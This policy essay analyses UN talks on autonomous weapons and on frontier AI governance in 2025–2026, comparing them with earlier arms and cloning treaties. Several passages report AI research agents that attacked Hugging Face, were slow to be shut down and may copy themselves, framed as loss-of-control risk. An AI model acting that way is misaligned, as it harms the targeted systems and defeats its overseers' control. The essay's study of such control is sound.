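- A pilot steers a drone by remote control, picks a target and fires. The drone is not autonomous, so neither part applies.
- A ship's gun automatically shoots down incoming missiles while the crew stand ready to switch it off. It is autonomous, but it targets objects in a predictable way, so the restrictions apply.
- A drone patrols a town and attacks anyone who matches a stored description of a fighter. The ban applies because it targets people, however accurate it is.
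- A drone hunts tanks, but its software adapts during the mission so that nobody can foresee what it will attack. The ban applies because it is unpredictable.

One objection is that such weapons might spare civilians. Supporters told Swissinfo that machines would aim more accurately than soldiers and would not act out of fear or revenge. The ICRC does not think accuracy settles the matter. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds called leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm "a moral red line that we cannot cross", according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). If machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban on targeting people would lead to more civilian deaths, and only someone who shared the ICRC's moral view would accept that. The case against unpredictable weapons does not depend on that view, because a commander cannot keep a weapon away from civilians without knowing what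 it will attack.

Existing international law applies to autonomous weapons, and Russia argued in 2018 that it was enough. Armies must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, and commanders remain responsible for what their weapons do. But these are standards rather than rules, and a court would normally apply them only after people had died. The court would also struggle to judge a commander who had expected the machine to behave differently.

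### What counts as human control

Governments and campaigners use different definitions of an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's definition covers any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a provisional draft by the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

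The extra verb could exempt some weapons from the rules. Suppose a soldier marks a convoy of ten trucks on a screen, and a drone then selects which truck to hit. Under the ICRC's definition, the drone is autonomous because it made the selection. Under the draft, a government could argue that the soldier had identified the target, so the drone fell outside the rules. Delegates were still discussing ICRC wording on these "critical functions" in September 2025 (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*).

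Control is even harder to define. Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", while US military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that more easily covers decisions made long before an attack. For example, an officer might send 50 drones to attack anything resembling a tank within an area of 100 square kilometres over the next six hours. The officer has exercised judgement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. But few campaigners would call this meaningful control, because nobody will see the individual targets or be able to stop an attack on a tractor that looks like a tank.

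In September 2026 the expert group adopted a final report that affirms the need for both human control and human judgement, and accepts restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The group dropped references to the design and development of weapons, so the rules might apply only when an army uses one. It also removed the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Without them, it is harder to write a test for banning unpredictable weapons. The group also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to humanitarian law, which leaves out the human rights law that would normally apply to police using such weapons.

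### The review conference of November 2026

Every five years the parties hold a review conference, which can launch negotiations on a new protocol. Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching such negotiations. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups called for the negotiations to last one year. The United States suggested five years of talks on optional guidelines.

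Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying *The Guardian*, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, while China expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to consider one. France may have been more flexible than this suggests, since HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* describes it as seeking a mix of binding and optional measures.

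Delegates spent much of the week on procedure. On the first day, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, which forced delegates to continue in informal meetings. On Thursday it repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia was obstructing on purpose and that the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. The conference also excluded several countries that had not joined the convention, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the president in protest. Because of these disputes, delegates reached no agreement on reviewing how well countries were following the convention's existing rules.

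Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, they settled on "develop", though other accounts say the word was "elaborate". Two of the expert group's earlier instructions, in official UN documents (UN, 2022; UN, 2025), show how far the mandate has moved.

| Year of decision | What the parties told the experts to do |
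|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions about the technology |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus within two years, and recommend whether it should be binding |

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that the outcome fell short of what UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted, which was for countries to conclude such an instrument by the end of 2026. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, took the outcome as proof that multilateral diplomacy could still deliver results in a divided world.

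Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International accused governments of putting off the problem for two more years. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Nakamitsu is right that the mandate has advanced, because the experts must now produce an instrument by a deadline rather than a list of parts for one. But the campaigners describe more accurately what it will restrain. The instrument could be a set of optional guidelines, any party can still reject a binding one in 2028, and the deadline puts no pressure on a government that would be happy to see the talks fail.

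### Why the ban on blinding lasers succeeded

The same forum has banned a new weapon before. At its first review conference, in October 1995, the parties adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. Well over 100 countries have since joined the protocol, including the United States, Russia and China. It has no inspectors, but armies are not known to have used such lasers widely in war.

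The definition was clear and narrow. The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary glasses. It sets the threshold for damage at vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes. It excludes accidental blindness from other military lasers, such as those that measure distances or guide bombs, so armies kept almost every laser they already valued.

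Blinding lasers also offered little military advantage. A soldier with a rifle could already stop an enemy, and generals had reason to fear what lasers would do to their own troops and pilots. Autonomous weapons are much harder to give up because they can react faster than people and keep soldiers out of danger. A drone that chooses its own target can also continue its attack after the enemy jams its radio link, which makes autonomy especially valuable in a war like Ukraine's.

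The third difference is timing. In 1995, blinding lasers were close to widespread use but not yet part of normal warfare. A Chinese company was offering one for sale, and the US Army cancelled its own portable laser that year. Autonomous weapons have gone further than those lasers had. Activists say drones have already attacked on their own in some conflicts, though not yet on a large scale.

There is only one success to compare, so nobody can be sure how much each difference mattered. But timing probably mattered less than military value, because talks on autonomous weapons also began early. The United States and Russia were already refusing a treaty in 2018, when fully autonomous weapons did not exist. The definition is unclear partly because opponents of a treaty had predictability and other useful terms removed from the text.

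Drafters could copy the laser protocol by banning only weapons designed to find and attack people, exempting missile defences and tank-hunting drones. This narrower ban would be easier to define, but states would not necessarily accept it more readily, because drones that hunt soldiers may be among the most useful autonomous weapons. It would also be harder to check, because a software update could make a tank-hunting drone hunt people without changing anything an inspector could see from outside.

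### Treaties without the main producers

Since the 1990s the convention's parties have agreed on rules for clearing unexploded munitions but have not banned another type of weapon. Countries that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, negotiated outside the convention. They invited any country willing to accept a ban, so those that refused could not block an agreement.

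| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in the CCW | In 1996 the parties restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them | In 2006 the parties could not agree to negotiate a ban |
| Country that led the alternative | Canada | Norway |
| From launch to signing | 14 months, ending in December 1997 | 22 months, ending in December 2008 |
| Countries that joined | More than 160 | About 110 |
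| Some that stayed out | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Brazil |

Both treaties took less than two years, but most of the countries with the largest arsenals never joined. Brazil, one of the seven countries that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons, makes cluster munitions and stayed out of the treaty banning them.

A treaty can still influence countries outside it. The United States is not a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, but it has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. It still decided to send such mines to Ukraine in 2024, a year after it began sending cluster munitions. Members may also leave when they feel threatened, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did because of Russia, which never joined the treaty.

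Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could also go through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote rather than consensus. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference, the Assembly adopted it within days by 154 votes to three. In October 2026, 163 countries backed a resolution in one of the Assembly's committees calling for negotiations on an autonomous weapons instrument, according to Anews. That is 84 percent of UN members, far more than the 100 or so that supported binding rules in Geneva. But voting for a resolution commits a government to little, and the Assembly cannot make any country join the resulting treaty.

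Such a treaty might attract fewer military powers than the earlier bans on mines and cluster munitions. Britain, France, Germany and Japan all joined those bans, but in Geneva they reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement. This may be why supporters have not yet left the convention. Campaigners told Swissinfo in 2019 that they might seek a treaty elsewhere. Two years later they declared the forum a dead end, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

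A ban could still do some good if the main producers did not join. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute points out that criminals and armed groups can buy or build simple autonomous weapons, so members could make private possession a crime and control exports of the parts. The ban would not protect members from the army of a country that had not joined.

Supporters can pursue more than one route. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but they accepted the weaker restrictions on mines that the convention's parties adopted in 1996. Autonomous weapons could end up with a similar arrangement, in which most countries accept a ban and the military powers agree to narrower limits. Countries that want the ban could start drafting it now, without waiting for the experts' instrument in 2028.

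## The United Nations and the governance of civilian AI

The United Nations deals with civilian AI separately from autonomous weapons. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly conference on civilian AI, neither of which can forbid anything. After the intrusions by AI agents in mid-2026, governments launched three appeals for tighter control of frontier AI. All three include requests for independent testing and shared reports of serious incidents, but none contains a prohibition.

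### A panel that advises and a Dialogue that discusses

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than on behalf of their governments. Its first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that panel reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and cover only non-military AI. UN officials support the panel but cannot direct its scientific work or overrule its findings.

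Under this mandate, the panel could report that a model helps novices make a nerve agent and that existing safeguards would not stop them, but it could not tell governments to ban the model. The UN's climate panel works under a similar restriction. Governments adopted a climate convention in 1992, two years after the panel's first report, but binding emission limits for individual countries came only with the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect in 2005.

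The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. It is a place for discussion and cannot adopt binding rules.

The Geneva meeting's main achievement was to bring together about 170 countries, 111 of which had never joined any discussion on AI before, according to UN Secretary-General António Guterres. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who led the discussions on safety, report "some common ground" on how to begin governing AI. They want independent testers to check new systems against agreed thresholds before release. They also say the arrangement has a basic flaw, because the scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks with no structured way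 to talk to each other.

### What the panel reported

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* five days before the Geneva meeting. The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence to act well but may not get clear evidence until it is too late.

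Ressa said the panel included only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This makes the warnings harder to dismiss as the views of a few alarmed researchers, but it may also exclude early signs of danger that experts still dispute.

The panel's first short brief, released on 21 September, examined the attack on Hugging Face. Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long feared in combination had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The brief warns that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones, though it does not predict a severe loss of control.

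The brief appeared less than four weeks after OpenAI's technical report on the attack, which is fast for an international body. But the panel cannot compel a company to hand over its records, and it would have had much less to assess if OpenAI had published nothing. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports the brief's figures as about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. These match the figures from METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate.

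### Three appeals in nine weeks

Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on the day the brief came out. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed in November. Two weeks later, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres asked for a risk management framework within a year.

| | Call for Control | Paris Call | Bridgetown summit |
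|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 23 November 2026 |
| Support | 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders by 23 November | An appeal by the hosts, with no known list of supporting states |
| Testing | Tests before release and independent evaluation | A common evaluation framework, with non-sensitive results made public | Common approaches to testing and independent evaluation |
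| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Timely sharing of information on serious cyber and loss of control incidents | More openness about serious incidents and near misses |
| Institution | States to explore a body that sets standards, enables verification and convenes them at capability thresholds | Signatories to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help | Independent oversight, with no new body specified |
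| Legal force | None | Voluntary commitments | None |
| Prohibitions | None | None | None |

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) goes furthest on institutions but lists no thresholds. It also does not directly call for a slowdown, as The Straits Times notes in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

Suppose the new institution convened states when a model might have reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had reported in early August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached it. Governments would have had less than four weeks to meet before OpenAI began releasing the model. They could have used the time to warn hospitals and banks, or to agree on conditions for release. But the Call for Control would not have required OpenAI to wait for governments.

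The Paris Call is the only one of the three that companies signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the first signatories, and the US Treasury secretary joined the discussions without signing. Google, Meta and China had not signed when *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on it the next day.

The Paris Call, published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), makes its most specific promise about shutdowns. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down any model operations within their control, including training and internal use. This addresses a real weakness, because it would cover research models like those that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI was slow to shut down completely. However, the text does not specify when developers must use these mechanisms.

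The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with their existing arrangements, so a company could refuse an evaluator and argue that it had kept its word. The French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisers of the red lines campaign, complained that the Paris Call lacked means of enforcement and shared limits on risk. The French presidency's announcement also included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

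The Bridgetown summit produced the least specific text but had the broadest aims. Guterres wants the framework to include every country, with shared safety measures, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, lowered expectations beforehand, saying "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation" (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). He described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems.

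One sentence in the Call for Control sounds like a red line, stating that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". But it does not specify who would be in breach if an agent escaped, how anyone would prove it or what would follow, all of which a prohibition needs. The Paris Call comes closer to creating duties when it promises strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. If France banned self-replicating agents, this promise would commit the signatories to obeying the ban, but French law would already require them to obey it in France.

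### American and Chinese objections

The United States objects to global governance of AI in principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. In September, Trump dismissed the warnings from AI companies' leaders.

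There is a serious argument for the American position. A UN body would include governments that might use AI safety rules to justify censorship, and the burden of any limit on frontier models would fall mostly on American companies. The United States has been willing to talk, sending officials to both Paris and Bridgetown and agreeing to a warning channel with China, but those arrangements leave it free to decide what its companies may build.

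China presents itself as the defender of global governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for a UN institution, and in 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. Both proposals stress equal access to AI. The 2023 text also opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, a clear reference to American export controls.

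China can favour UN rules and still distrust limits on development because it has much less computing power than the United States. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the UN panel's estimate that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 percent. A treaty that froze each country's computing power would preserve that five-to-one advantage. A ceiling on the computing power used in each training run would be fairer, because neither country could exceed it however many chips it owned, but the country with more chips could still run more projects below the ceiling and serve more customers.

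Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the American or Chinese government had committed to the Bridgetown appeal. If both stayed out, the framework would apply to a small part of frontier development. By the panel's count, American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13.

### Access comes first for many countries

Most governments in Bridgetown considered having too little AI as pressing a problem as dangerous AI. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres is seeking about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to build countries' AI skills and infrastructure, but the summit's closing statement named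 no donors.

A government with almost no computing power has reason to suspect that rich countries will limit AI before its own country has benefited. It may also fear that compulsory tests will be too expensive for its developers. A limit could avoid much of this concern by applying only to the few companies that train frontier models and exempting schools, clinics and small firms that adapt existing models.

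Access and safety are also connected. A panel brief released the day before the summit found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent when asked in English, but answer the same question in a language its developer barely tested. Only someone who speaks that language is likely to find the gap. Funding local testers would therefore help enforce a red line as well as improve the product.

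allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, also agreed that a frontier AI company should pay compensation if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. The Paris Call only asks governments to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Even if they did, a small country would still have to win its case and collect the money from a company with few assets there.

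### Military AI, verification and speed

The panel's mandate excludes military AI, and the Bridgetown discussions also left it out. Diplomats in Geneva deal with autonomous weapons, but neither their talks nor the civilian process would clearly cover a frontier model that a defence ministry trained to break into foreign networks. A company could also move sensitive research into a military contract to avoid civilian inspectors. Excluding military AI made it easier to bring governments together, but a prohibition with the same exclusion would miss some of the most dangerous systems.

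Governments have also not agreed on who would check civilian models. The panel's preliminary report found that the institutions needed for independent assessments "remain embryonic". The Paris Call looks to an existing international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. That network can help testers compare their methods, but it cannot order a company to give them access. At the same meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states might monitor models in different ways.

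Countries that test the same model with different methods could get different results. If British testers let an agent work for ten hours and Japanese testers stopped it after one, Britain might find that the agent could break into a bank while Japan found that it could not. Countries would need to agree on the test and on whose result counted before they could act together. The Norwegian-Finnish proposal for an institution that sets standards and enables verification is meant to address this problem, although the word "enables" leaves open whether the institution would have its own inspectors.

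Guterres's timetable would produce a framework by about November 2027. AI is advancing so fast that a fixed capability limit could be out of date by then. A framework that created a permanent technical body with the authority to revise its tests would last longer, but governments would have to trust that body with decisions they could not individually veto.

The campaign for a framework will also lose its main advocate when Guterres leaves office at the end of December. He has said he will urge his successor to give AI special attention, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

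### The cloning ban that became a declaration

The UN has tried before to ban a dangerous use of a new technology. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding treaty against reproductive cloning, or creating a baby who is a genetic copy of another person. Almost every government opposed the practice.

The United States, Costa Rica and many other countries wanted the treaty to ban all human cloning, including the cloning of embryos for medical research. Belgium, Britain and others would accept a ban on cloned babies but wanted each country to set its own rules on research. Supporters of the wider ban feared that a narrow treaty would imply approval of research that destroyed embryos. In November 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question.

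The General Assembly gave up on a treaty and in March 2005 adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". A government that thought embryo research was compatible with human dignity could read this as no restriction on it. Britain voted against the declaration and continued to allow the research.

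Governments failed to adopt a widely supported limit because they disagreed about how much else to forbid. Supporters of AI red lines could repeat the mistake. Some want to stop AI agents from copying themselves without permission, while others want to prohibit superintelligence altogether. If the second group thought a narrow treaty permitted everything it left out, they might block the only limit available. Negotiators could reduce that risk by starting with one narrow prohibition and stating that it doesn't imply approval of anything else.

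The precedent is encouraging in that dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning in their own laws and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. But cloning people offered little money or military advantage, so there was less incentive to break national bans than there would be to break a ban on advanced AI.

### A coalition with a market, or agreement by everyone

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, President Emmanuel Macron suggested that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they could sell in a market. France could not easily impose this alone, because the AI Act sets the main conditions for selling AI throughout the EU. A coalition would be in a stronger position. Japan, Britain, France and Canada all signed the Paris Call, and their combined economies are nearly half the size of the American economy.

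The threat of exclusion works only if obeying costs a company less than leaving. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, $5 billion of it in coalition countries. It would probably accept an outside test costing $50 million. But if the coalition forbade a system that the developer expected to earn $10 billion elsewhere, the developer would earn more by leaving the coalition's market. The coalition could therefore use market access to require testing and incident reports much more easily than to stop the most valuable systems. Market access would also give it little influence over a model that its developer never sold.

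Excluding a model would hurt the coalition too, because its hospitals and businesses would lose a product that their competitors could use. The United States might also retaliate with tariffs, which Trump has threatened over other countries' digital rules. Accepting principles is too weak a condition to justify that risk, because Anthropic and OpenAI have already signed and would have to change very little. A requirement to pass a particular test would affect every company equally.

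This strategy worked for the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community first signed to protect the ozone layer. Its rules restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, and every UN member has since joined. But the United States, one of the largest producers of those chemicals, was among the first to sign, and manufacturers were developing substitutes. An AI coalition would begin without the leading producer, and nobody has a safe substitute for the most capable models.

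Waiting for universal agreement has advantages. An agreement that included the United States and China could cover research inside their companies, and poorer countries could influence the terms before those terms applied to them. But any government that benefits from having no limit could delay the agreement for years. Britain plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Brazil and is much smaller than the UN, but it also works by consensus.

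A coalition is the better place to begin, provided that any country can join. Its members could agree on one test, such as whether an agent sets up unauthorised copies of itself, recognise one another's results and ban any model that fails from their markets. They could also help to pay for testers in countries that join. The United States and China could still train a model that failed the test for their own use, but the companies building it would have to fix it before selling it to coalition members.
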